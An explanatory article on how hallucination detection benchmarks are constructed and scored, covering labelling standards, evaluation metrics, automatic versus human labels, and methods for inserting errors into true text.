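# How hallucination detection benchmarks are built: errors written into true text and hand-labelled model outputs

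## What a hallucination detection benchmark contains

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false, or that the model's source document does not support. A hallucination detector is a separate program that scores how likely a text is to contain such a statement. A hallucination detection benchmark is a collection of texts whose errors are already marked, which researchers use to test whether a detector works. Researchers build benchmarks in two main ways. They either write errors into true text or collect what models wrote and have people label it.

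### The parts of an item

An item in a hallucination detection benchmark consists of a prompt, an output, a reference and a label. For example, the prompt might be a request for a short biography of Ada Lovelace. The output reads: "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician. She was born in London in 1825. She wrote notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine." The reference is the text someone checks the output against to decide the label. Here it might be one line from an encyclopedia: "Ada Lovelace (1815–1852), English mathematician, wrote notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine." The birth year in the output is ten years too late, so the label is "hallucination".

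*OpenHalDet* (2026), a real benchmark that covers several kinds of generation task, also gives its grader known wrong answers where they exist. The grader labels each output as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Hallucination is the "positive" class, the one a detector is supposed to find, and abstentions are left out of the scoring. A cautious answer can also get a different label from a confident one with the same content. Under the guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for detectors, a wrong answer that comes with hesitation or an "I don't know" counts as an error, not a hallucination. A model that wrote "possibly 1825, but I am not sure" would not get the hallucination label that the confident biography receives.

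### Testing models and testing detectors

Many hallucination benchmarks measure how often a model hallucinates. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, ranks models by their average accuracy over four tasks. A detector benchmark measures how well a program tells hallucinated outputs from correct ones. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) explains that annotated outputs let researchers assess the factuality metrics themselves, rather than the systems that those metrics score. The same questions can be used for both purposes. *HalluScore* (2026) is a set of questions for measuring models, and the Halluscoring organisers had two people label 17 models' answers to those questions so that teams could test detectors on them.

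Testing a detector requires a trustworthy label on each output, but measuring a model's hallucination rate does not, because labelling errors can cancel out. If 30 of 100 outputs are hallucinated, a careless grader who misses 10 of them and wrongly marks 10 correct outputs as hallucinated still reports the correct rate of 30%. But 20 of the 100 labels are wrong, so a perfect detector tested against them would appear to be 80% accurate.

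### False, unsupported, or both

A text is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if its source document supports it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defined a hallucination as any span of a summary that the input document does not support. In one example, a model summarized an article about the race for London mayor and added the year of the election, 2016. The year was correct, but it counted as a hallucination because the article never gave it.

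They divided hallucinations into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the source, as when another summary of the same article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Extrinsic hallucinations, such as the year 2016, add material that the source does not contain. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives sharper definitions, in which intrinsic content contradicts the source and extrinsic content cannot be verified from it. If an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary's claim that the regulator rejected it is intrinsic. A remark about COVID-19 vaccine trials in China, which the article never mentions, is extrinsic and may be true.

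How often the two standards part depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in their summaries were also factually wrong, so true additions were rare there. They should be commoner where the reference is a few words long and the model answers in full sentences. For that setting Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote both labelling rules out. With *a* for the answer, *R* for the reference and *c* for a single claim in the answer:

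- faithfulness label = 1 if some claim *c* in *a* has R ⊭ c (the reference does not support it);
- factuality label = 1 if some claim *c* in *a* has R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts it), or if *c* is a specific, checkable claim and is untrue.

The Lovelace biography gets a 1 under both rules because the year is wrong. If the year were corrected to 1815, the faithfulness label would stay at 1 because the encyclopedia line does not mention London, but the factuality label would drop to 0 because Lovelace was born there.

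Two benchmarks can deliberately give the same output opposite labels. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked for his address, a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher in summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question answering might call it true. Liu and colleagues conclude that every benchmark assumes some reference for truth and some rule for which source prevails when sources conflict, and they want designers to state both. Readers can't infer these choices from a benchmark's terminology alone. HalluScore, for instance, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that misreads the question.

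### What carries the label

A label can apply to a whole response or to a smaller part of it. A response-level benchmark labels the whole Lovelace biography as hallucinated, while a sentence-level benchmark marks only one of its three sentences as hallucinated. A claim is a single checkable proposition, and that sentence contains two, a true one about London and a false one about 1825. A span is a marked stretch of text, in this case only "1825". A token-level benchmark labels each token, one of the word pieces that models read and write.

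Labels on spans or sentences can be converted into labels on whole responses, but not the reverse. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected sentence labels for their benchmark TRIVIA+ and gave each response the strictest label among its sentences. Conversion changes the prevalence (the share of items that are hallucinations). If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of ten-sentence responses would contain an error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Annotators who label spans also disagree about where an error begins and ends.

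### Scoring a detector

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares a classifier on two sets of 20 items. The table below presents the paper's numbers as if the task were hallucination detection, with a last row added for a detector that flags everything.

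| | 10 hallucinations in 20 | 5 hallucinations in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught / missed | 6 / 4 | 3 / 2 |
| Correct items flagged / passed | 4 / 6 | 6 / 9 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.40 |

In both columns, the detector catches 60% of hallucinations and raises a false alarm on 40% of correct items. Precision and F1 fall only because hallucinations make up a smaller share of the items. When half the items are hallucinations, the detector's F1 of 0.60 is lower than the F1 from flagging every item.

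These measures also require a yes-or-no answer, but many detectors return a score, so someone must choose a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximized F1 on the test set itself for their score-based detectors, and they acknowledge that the resulting values may be optimistic.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination above a randomly chosen correct item. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.3 and three correct items score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The first hallucination scores higher than all three correct items and the second scores higher than one, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 regardless of what fraction of the items are hallucinations.

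The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also summarizes performance over all thresholds. People commonly calculate it by averaging the precision at the rank of each hallucination. In the same example, the hallucinations are at rank 1 (precision 1/1) and rank 4 (precision 2/4), so the average is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of hallucinations, which is 2/5 or 0.40 in this example and would be 0.09 with one hallucination for every ten correct items.

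Because this baseline varies, raw AUPRC figures are easy to misread. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) labelled 1,908 sentences from biographies and other encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and found 73% of them at least partly inaccurate. A detector based on the probabilities GPT-3 had assigned to its own words reached an AUPRC of 83.2 (out of 100) for finding the inaccurate sentences and 54.0 for finding the accurate ones. Guessing would score 73.0 and 27.0 respectively, so the detector improved more on guessing when finding accurate sentences, despite the lower score.

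The same thing happens between benchmarks. SelfCheckGPT, a detector introduced by Manakul and colleagues, samples several answers to one prompt and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. Chen and colleagues ran one version of it on two hand-labelled sets of answers to questions about supplied documents. On TRIVIA+, with 35% hallucinations, AUROC was 0.729 and AUPRC was 0.547. On Dolly, with 44.5%, AUROC was slightly lower at 0.708, but AUPRC was much higher at 0.673. The difference in prevalence probably explains why AUPRC was higher on Dolly even though AUROC was lower, but Dolly is small enough that chance may also have played a part.

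Kappa measures how much annotators agree on the labels, not how well the detector performs. Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example with two doctors and 20 heart-rate traces. The doctors agree on 17 traces, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha adds a correction for small samples.

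Reported agreement between annotators varies widely. Halluscoring 2026 reports a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94 for each of its 17 models, while Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 for TRIVIA+, whose annotators had to check answers against documents of up to 94,000 characters. Agreement also depends on the number of categories. For the GPT-3 passages, it was 0.595 when annotators distinguished major from minor inaccuracy and 0.748 after Manakul and colleagues merged the two.

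### Where the errors come from

The false sentence "She was born in London in 1825" could enter a benchmark in several ways. It is a natural error if a model wrote it while answering an ordinary request, an edited error if a benchmark builder changed 1815 to 1825 in a true biography, and an instructed error if someone told a model to write a plausible but false biography. It is an elicited error if the builder withheld the encyclopedia line the model needed and the model guessed, because the builder created the conditions for a falsehood without asking for one. Edited and instructed errors, along with errors that people write themselves, are constructed errors. The sentence is identical in every case, but over thousands of items, the methods differ in which mistakes they produce and how often.

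*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detection benchmarks, sorts them by origin into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. Semi-natural corresponds roughly to elicited. Its examples are PsiloQA, which withheld the context a model needed, and HaluEval-Wild, which selected real user queries likely to cause failures. Synthetic covers HaDes, made by altering true text; HaluEval, made by having a model write false answers; and FaithEval, made by tampering with source documents. Including FaithEval makes the category somewhat wider than constructed errors, because a model misled by an altered document may still be making its own mistake. Chen and colleagues divide errors more simply into organic and injected, and count HaluEval-Wild as organic.

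For Belikova and Rykov, origin is one reason why a detector has no score of its own, only a score on a given benchmark. They write the score of detector *d* on benchmark *B* as

S(d; B) = 𝔼 [ μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) ], where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)) and (x, y, E, ℓ) comes from D.

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, *E* the available evidence, ℓ the benchmark's label and *D* the distribution of items. Π converts the detector's output into the kind of label the benchmark uses, μ compares the result with ℓ, and 𝔼 averages over items. For the Lovelace item, a detector might score the three sentences 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the benchmark labels whole responses, Π could take the highest score and call anything above 0.5 a hallucination. This matches the benchmark's label, so μ is 1 for this item. The detector's final score is the average of μ over all items.

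The formula is literally correct for accuracy, which is an average over single items, but it is shorthand for F1 and AUROC, which depend on the whole set of predictions at once. With any of these metrics, *D*, Π, μ and the rule behind ℓ still belong to the benchmark or to its fit with the detector. Belikova and Rykov allow direct comparison of scores from two benchmarks only if these parts are sufficiently compatible. The SelfCheckGPT figures for TRIVIA+ and Dolly come from the same detector but different distributions of items.

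Even careful surveys can misclassify a benchmark by the origin of its errors. FavaBench contains natural errors, and Chen and colleagues mark it as organic, but Belikova and Rykov list it as synthetic, with injected factual errors. The confusion arises because the paper that introduced it, *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* by Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), describes two datasets. For the benchmark, the researchers gave 200 information-seeking prompts to ChatGPT and two Llama 2 chat models, and two trained students marked the errors in each of the 600 unaltered responses. The researchers wrote some of the prompts themselves and generated others from a template, but they chose prompts that required knowledge, not prompts known to cause model errors. The other dataset has about 35,000 passages, mostly from Wikipedia, into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 inserted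 errors on instruction, one type at a time. The researchers used this dataset to train FAVA, a detector introduced in the same paper, and then tested FAVA on the natural errors in FavaBench.

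## Why existing question-answering datasets could not test detectors

When Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT in March 2023, they reported that no standard dataset for hallucination detection existed. Researchers had hundreds of thousands of questions with correct answers, as well as fact-checking claims and labelled summaries, but they lacked open-ended factual text written by a model, with a label on each statement. Manakul and colleagues therefore had to generate passages with GPT-3 and label them by hand.

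### What the older datasets lacked

TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset from 2017, has 650,000 entries, each with a trivia question, its answer and supporting documents. One question, for example, asks for Bruce Willis's real first name. The dataset includes the correct answers but no model responses, so it contains no hallucinations for a detector to find.

A hallucination label applies to a particular output for a question, so adding labels to the questions alone would not help. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, gave the same 10,000 TriviaQA questions to six models. Falcon-40B answered 67% of them correctly and OPT-6.7B only 26%, so on at least 41% of the questions Falcon-40B was right and OPT-6.7B was wrong. Each new model's answers therefore need their own labels. Some detectors also use a model's internal activations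 as it generates text, and testing these requires outputs from that model.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is a partial exception. It lists false answers beside the true ones, for instance that eating watermelon will make watermelons grow in your stomach. But people wrote those answers in advance, so they are constructed errors. Fact-checking datasets have the same limitation. Annotators wrote the claims in FEVER, a large dataset from 2018, by rewriting sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes making them false. Manakul and colleagues similarly thought that the errors in HaDes, the benchmark made by altering true text, might not reflect the ones models make.

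Labelled summaries came closest to a usable test. Chen and colleagues list two benchmarks from 2022, SummaC and TLHD-CNNDM, that contain model-written summaries with human labels. However, those labels record whether a particular article supports the summary. The question about Bruce Willis comes without an article, so an answer to it can't be labelled that way. Manakul and colleagues' complaint was therefore accurate for open-ended factual text, but summarization researchers already had some labelled data.

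### Labelling by match with the reference answer

The usual workaround is to run a model on the questions in an existing dataset and compare each output with the reference answer. Outputs that match count as correct, and the rest count as hallucinations. The reference answer is used only for labelling and is not part of the detector's input. This method takes almost no effort per item, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model appears.

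Snyder and colleagues' study, which first appeared in December 2023, is an example. They used TriviaQA and T-REx, a collection of facts stored as triples such as (Tsar Peter I, Moscow, born in). They turned the triples into questions about capitals, founders and birthplaces, with up to 10,000 questions of each kind. Where several triples fitted one question, they accepted any of the answers, so both Atlanta and Tbilisi counted as the capital of Georgia. They had six models answer the questions, two sizes each of OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, with up to 100 tokens per answer.

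Models often add extra words to a correct answer, so requiring an exact match would reject too many correct answers. Snyder and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitalization. If the reference is "Berlin", both "Berlin" and "Berlin, which is also its most populous city" count as correct.

Under the containment rule, 33% of Falcon-40B's answers counted as hallucinations on TriviaQA, 55% on capitals, 67% on founders and 94% on birthplaces. Snyder and colleagues used these labels to train and test small classifiers on signals from inside the model at the first token of its answer. On Falcon-40B's TriviaQA answers, a classifier using the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.72, and one using the probabilities of possible next tokens reached 0.60. Two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.50 and 0.54 on the same task. All of these results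 depend on how well the containment rule substitutes for human judgement.

To check this, the three researchers independently labelled 100 of Falcon-40B's TriviaQA answers. The rule matched their majority vote on 98. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. The check covered only one model and one dataset, and it left out the birthplace questions, on which the models did worst.

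The two failures went in opposite directions:

- **A correct answer labelled as a hallucination.** The question asked which item belonging to the Amazonian queen Hippolyte Hercules had to fetch. The reference answer was "Magical Girdle". Falcon-40B wrote about "the girdle of Hippolyte", which the researchers accepted, but the word "magical" was missing.
- **A hallucination labelled as correct.** The question asked which British prime minister was the first Earl of Stockton. TriviaQA accepts either "Harold Macmillan" or "Earl of Stockton". Falcon-40B merely repeated the question, which contains the second of these.

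### From one fact to a paragraph

Containment works well when the output makes one short claim. If the question asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers with only a city name, checking that name checks the whole output. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one fact per output, and they leave texts with several facts, such as biographies, to later work.

A longer output can contain the right answer and still be false. In an example from Valjakka and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris, founded in 1887". The containment rule would accept this because it includes "Paris", but their human annotators were to label such an answer a hallucination because the date is wrong.

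A response can also mention the right answer without giving it as the answer. When asked which Scottish hero became Guardian of Scotland in 1297, Falcon-40B named Robert the Bruce, but the correct answer is William Wallace. If the model had written a paragraph about Robert the Bruce that mentioned Wallace in passing, the rule would have marked the wrong answer as correct.

A request for a short biography of Ada Lovelace doesn't have a reference answer of this kind. A researcher could search for the string "1815", which would catch a biography with the wrong birth year but miss one that gave the right year and said she was born in Paris.

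Other detector papers measure similarity instead of containment, which creates a different problem with long answers. Many use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *n* words and the reference has *m*, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*n* + *m*).

One question in Valjakka and colleagues' data asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied with a correct 19-word sentence that named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. Only one word matches the reference, so the word-overlap score is 2 / (19 + 1) = 0.10, whereas the one-word reply "Melbourne" would score 1. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six words or more scores below 0.3.

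Valjakka and colleagues found that detector papers use different criteria for a correct answer. One paper counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is above 0.3, while others use 0.5. Some instead compare sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), with similarity cut-offs of 0.5 or 0.9. Another uses GPT-4 to judge whether the model's answer means the same as the reference. The same answer could therefore count as correct in one paper and as a hallucination in another. The ROUGE-L cut-offs suit models that reply in a few words better than chat models that reply in full sentences.

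### How automatic labels compare with human ones

In *The Labeling Problem* (October 2026), Valjakka and colleagues measured how far such labels differ from human judgement. They sampled 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA (where questions require combining several facts). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, giving 900 question–answer pairs.

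One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factuality, consulting outside sources where the reference answer did not settle a claim, and judged 401 to be hallucinations and 499 to be correct. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

The researchers then compared the first annotator's labels with those from several automatic sources. ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure an answer's similarity to the reference, and BERTScore does so by comparing word embeddings. The researchers also used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check whether each answer followed from the reference. The remaining sources were language models acting as judges, each of which labelled the answers once with a prompt based on the faithfulness rule and once with one based on the factuality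 rule. The table gives results for the main sources, with errors summed over the three answering models.

| Label source | Kappa with human labels, range over the three models | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35–0.47 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.32–0.49 | 146 | 123 |
| NLI model | 0.03–0.05 | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 0.19–0.53 | 255 | 15 |
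| GPT-5-mini, factuality prompt | 0.63–0.77 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.02–0.31 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factuality prompt | 0.62–0.78 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.69–0.74 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factuality prompt | 0.71–0.76 | 54 | 58 |

The NLI model flagged 94% of the correct answers because a reference such as "Melbourne" does not include the state of Victoria. ROUGE-L mostly made the opposite error and failed to flag wrong answers, but only because the researchers had tuned its cut-off to the human labels. The best cut-offs on the full data were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 that detector papers use. At those higher values, ROUGE-L would have flagged a large share of the correct full-sentence answers.

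GPT-5.4 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 under the faithfulness prompt, although the two were about equally good under the factuality prompt. GPT-5.4 may have applied the faithfulness instruction more literally, and its labels count as errors only because the annotator was labelling factuality, so this result doesn't make it the weaker judge. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that a capable judge can still produce the wrong labels if its instructions leave the standard unclear or specify the wrong one.

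The factuality prompt was also longer and more structured, which could have explained its advantage. To separate the effect of the standard from that of the format, the researchers wrote a short version of the factuality prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Changing the standard from faithfulness to factuality raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with structured ones. Adding structure raised kappa by 0.03 for the factuality prompt and lowered it by 0.10 for the faithfulness prompt.

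In another experiment, they took answers that both annotators had judged correct and deleted everything except the part that answered the question, which removed about two-thirds of the words. GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt flagged 73 of 138 such answers in their original form and 32 after the cuts. True statements beyond the answer itself therefore caused more than half of its false alarms on these answers.

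Even with the factuality prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. Small judges could also do badly with this prompt. Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations with it, compared with 108 with the faithfulness prompt. The human labels have limits too, since they come mostly from one person and 258 of the answers stopped mid-text at the length limit.

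*The Labeling Problem* does not show whether better labels would change the ranking of detectors, because Valjakka and colleagues ran no detectors. They cite two 2025 papers, by Janiak and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues, as evidence that poorly matched metrics can misrank methods. To see how this could happen, suppose there are four answers: one short and correct, one long and correct, one short and wrong, and one long and wrong. Detector A gives high scores to both wrong answers and low scores to both correct ones. Detector B ignores the content and gives high scores to long answers.

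With accurate labels, A has an AUROC of 1 and B has 0.5, counting ties as half. If the labels instead come from a faithfulness rule that also flags the long correct answer because of its additions, only the short correct answer remains in the correct class, which leaves three pairs to compare. Under these labels, each detector ranks two pairs correctly and ties on the third, so both have an AUROC of 2.5/3, or 0.83, even though A is a perfect detector and B only measures length.

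### Whether a standard existed by 2026

By 2026 researchers had dozens of detection benchmarks but no common standard. *OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, lists the models and datasets on which earlier papers tested their detectors. SelfCheckGPT was tested on passages written by GPT-3. EigenScore, which compares a model's internal activations across several sampled answers, was tested on OPT and LLaMA models with three question-answering datasets. SAPLMA, a probe, was tested on OPT and Llama 2 with true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. These three evaluations share no dataset, so a difference between their scores could come from the detector, the model or the data.

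*OpenHalDet* provides a shared procedure for testing detectors. Its developers collected prompts from 17 datasets covering question answering, summarization, mathematics, code and other tasks. They ran four main models on the prompts, labelled the responses and tested 16 detectors on the same responses. One of the datasets, RAGTruth, already had human labels, but they applied only to older models' responses, so the developers labelled the new responses automatically.

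Under these common conditions, no family of detectors performed best everywhere. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that used only text averaged an AUROC of 0.661, those that also used output probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that used internal activations averaged 0.659. Individual detectors varied much more. SEP, a probe that estimates how much a model's answers would vary in meaning, averaged 0.81 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.66 with Llama-3.2-3B, so testing it on only one of these models would have been misleading.

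The labels are the weak point of *OpenHalDet* as a standard. GPT-4o-mini assigned them by comparing each response with the reference answers, and the developers say the labels are not a final, human-certified judgement. The developers instructed GPT-4o-mini to label a response correct if it agrees with an accepted answer, and a hallucination if it introduces fabricated facts. If the accepted answer is "Paris", the response "Paris, founded in 1887" does both, and the instructions give neither rule priority. The developers also describe unsupported content as grounds for a hallucination label, the criterion that produced many false alarms for Valjakka and colleagues. They did not test GPT-4o-mini with these instructions, so the size of the problem in *OpenHalDet* is unknown.

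Chen and colleagues approached the question from the other side in May 2026 by listing what a good benchmark should have. They chose seven properties:

- natural errors;
- test labels that people have verified;
- long source documents;
- training labels with realistic mistakes in them;
- both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations;
- outputs from several models;
- material from several domains.

They checked 23 earlier benchmarks and found that none had all seven. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, does.

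This result is weaker evidence against the earlier benchmarks than it seems. Chen and colleagues wrote the list of properties themselves and say it is not exhaustive, and a benchmark built to satisfy a list will naturally do well on it. One property is also enough to produce the result, because none of the 23 earlier benchmarks fully met the requirement for training labels with realistic mistakes. That property matters to people who train detectors on imperfect labels, but a benchmark can test detectors well without it.

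If that requirement is dropped, two of the earlier benchmarks, RAGTruth and one version of Dolly, meet the other six. Both have drawbacks that a checklist does not show. The Dolly set has only 100 items, and the source documents in RAGTruth's question-answering portion average about 1,300 characters, compared with 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Most of the 23 combine natural errors with human labels, the two properties that Chen and colleagues consider essential. Manakul and colleagues could find no such dataset for open-ended text in 2023. By 2026, researchers had to choose among many, with different models, tasks and labelling rules.

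## Making errors by replacing words in true text

The simplest way to get marked errors is to insert them into true text. A benchmark builder who changes the birth year in a biography of Ada Lovelace knows where the error is, so nobody has to search the passage for mistakes. The original text serves as the reference.

A program can make thousands of such changes. In *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a language model proposes small replacements in a correct answer. Together, they must change less than 30% of the answer's text. Ordinary code then applies them and records the exact position of each.

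The method's weakness is that replacing a word does not always make a sentence false. If the program replaced "mathematician" with "writer" in the Lovelace biography, the sentence would still be true, because she was both. Benchmark builders therefore either choose replacements that are almost certain to be false or have people check the results.

### Swaps by rule

For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues needed a large set of labelled sentences to train a detector of factual errors in summaries, but labelling that many by hand was too expensive. They studied the output of summarization models and found that most factual errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while wrong negations were less common. They then wrote a program that takes sentences from news articles and inserts these errors.

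| Swap | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien |
| Pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |

The program takes replacement names and numbers from the same article, so the wrong name is one that a careless summary might contain. But it groups people, places and institutions together, so it can replace a person with a place, as when it replaced a football coach's name with "Bordeaux". *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which builds training data for detecting translation errors, still uses entity swaps but replaces people only with people and places only with places.

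To get correct examples with new wording, Kryściński and colleagues translated sentences into another language and back. They also duplicated or deleted random words in the training examples, because summarization models make these errors too. The finished dataset had 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them labelled inconsistent with the article.

These labels can be wrong. Suppose an article reports that Smith and Jones both attended a meeting. Replacing "Smith" with "Jones" in "Smith attended the meeting" produces a sentence that the article supports, but the program labels it inconsistent. A small share of such mistakes matters less in training data than in a test, and Kryściński and colleagues used the swaps only for training. For development and testing, they hand-labelled 1,434 sentences from real model summaries.

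The FactCC detector reached 74% accuracy on the 503 test sentences, with both classes weighted equally. The same underlying model scored about 52% when trained on existing datasets for entailment or fact-checking. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense. People easily spot such violations, but it is hard to write a rule that creates them by altering a sentence.

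In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used tables to make short, clearly true or false statements for testing SAPLMA, their probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations). They turned table rows about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies into true sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false version, they replaced the value with one from a random row, such as 34 for hydrogen's atomic number, and drew again if the two values matched.

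For a sixth topic, scientific facts, the researchers asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and the researchers removed 48 whose labels either person questioned. The finished dataset has 6,084 statements.

Drawing again ensures that the new value differs from the old one, but the resulting statement may still be true. For example, one of the true statements places Oranjestad in Aruba, but Sint Eustatius also has a town called Oranjestad. Replacing Aruba with Sint Eustatius would have produced a true statement labelled false. Random draws can also produce absurd errors, such as the statement that the whale has large ears and a long snout for finding termites.

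Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with the model OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B. They also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written and three people had labelled. On these, accuracy at the same OPT layer fell to 60%, or 66% after they adjusted the threshold using some of the sentences. They suggest that sentences built from a template are more clearly true or false than sentences a model writes freely. For example, all three people judged it false that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, but the researchers note that this is true in winter.

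### How HaDes replaces words

HaDes uses a language model to choose the replacements, so the new words fit their surroundings better than a random draw would. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, wanted to test detectors that judge single words without a source document. They took passages from English Wikipedia and altered them in three steps:

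1. **Mask.** A program hides words in the passage, starting from the third sentence. The opening sentences stay intact and provide context. The program hides a name of several words as one unit.
2. **Replace.** BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, fills each gap. The program removes the original word from BERT's options and samples from the ten likeliest words that remain.
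3. **Rank.** GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, scores 20 altered versions of the passage by how predictable their wording is. The program keeps the most predictable, and therefore usually the most fluent, version.

One published item comes from a passage about a woman who had a large family and lived with her grandparents. The passage says that she gave birth to her first child in 1933, and then that many of her friends attended her funeral in July 1926. The word "funeral" is marked and labelled 1, for hallucination.

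The published item does not include the original word, but suppose it was "wedding". In the first step, the program hides "wedding". In the second, BERT predicts what might follow "many of her friends attended her". "Wedding" is no longer an option, so the program might draw "funeral", "party" or "concert". In the third, GPT-2 rates the wording of the "funeral" version as more predictable than that of 19 others. The resulting sentence is fluent but describes something impossible, because the woman gives birth seven years after her funeral.

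A detector can solve this item without identifying the woman, because the two dates contradict each other. If the passage didn't mention the birth of her child, the detector would need outside information about her life or would have to guess from the general tone.

### Why people still had to label the replacements

BERT learned from a large amount of text and sometimes fills a gap with a different word that keeps the passage true. For example, if it replaced "wedding" with "marriage", the passage would not become false. The three steps produced about a million altered passages, but the program could not identify which ones contained hallucinations.

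Another approach is to accept this problem and label every change as an error. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from 2021 that removes words from a sentence and has BART, a model that can rewrite incomplete text, fill the gaps. A program then compares the new sentence with the old one and marks each inserted or substituted word as a hallucination. This takes almost no effort, but "marriage" would get the same label as "funeral". The labels were used to train a detector, where some noise is tolerable.

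Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead asked people to judge each replacement against the original Wikipedia passage, which the detector is not given. The label therefore records whether the new word agrees with that passage. Most replacements disagreed with it. In the early rounds of labelling, about 90% of items were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every item would have had an F1 of 0.95.

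To balance the classes, the researchers trained a BERT-based detector on the labels collected so far, used it to select another batch of unlabelled passages for people to label, and then retrained the detector. They did this for 14 rounds, with batches that grew from about 200 items to about 4,000. In the finished dataset, 54.5% of items are hallucinations.

The selection also favoured difficult items over obvious ones. This makes HaDes more useful for telling detectors apart, but the share of its items labelled as hallucinations does not measure how often BERT's replacements are false or how often a model hallucinates when it writes freely. A different selection model might also have produced a different benchmark from the same million passages.

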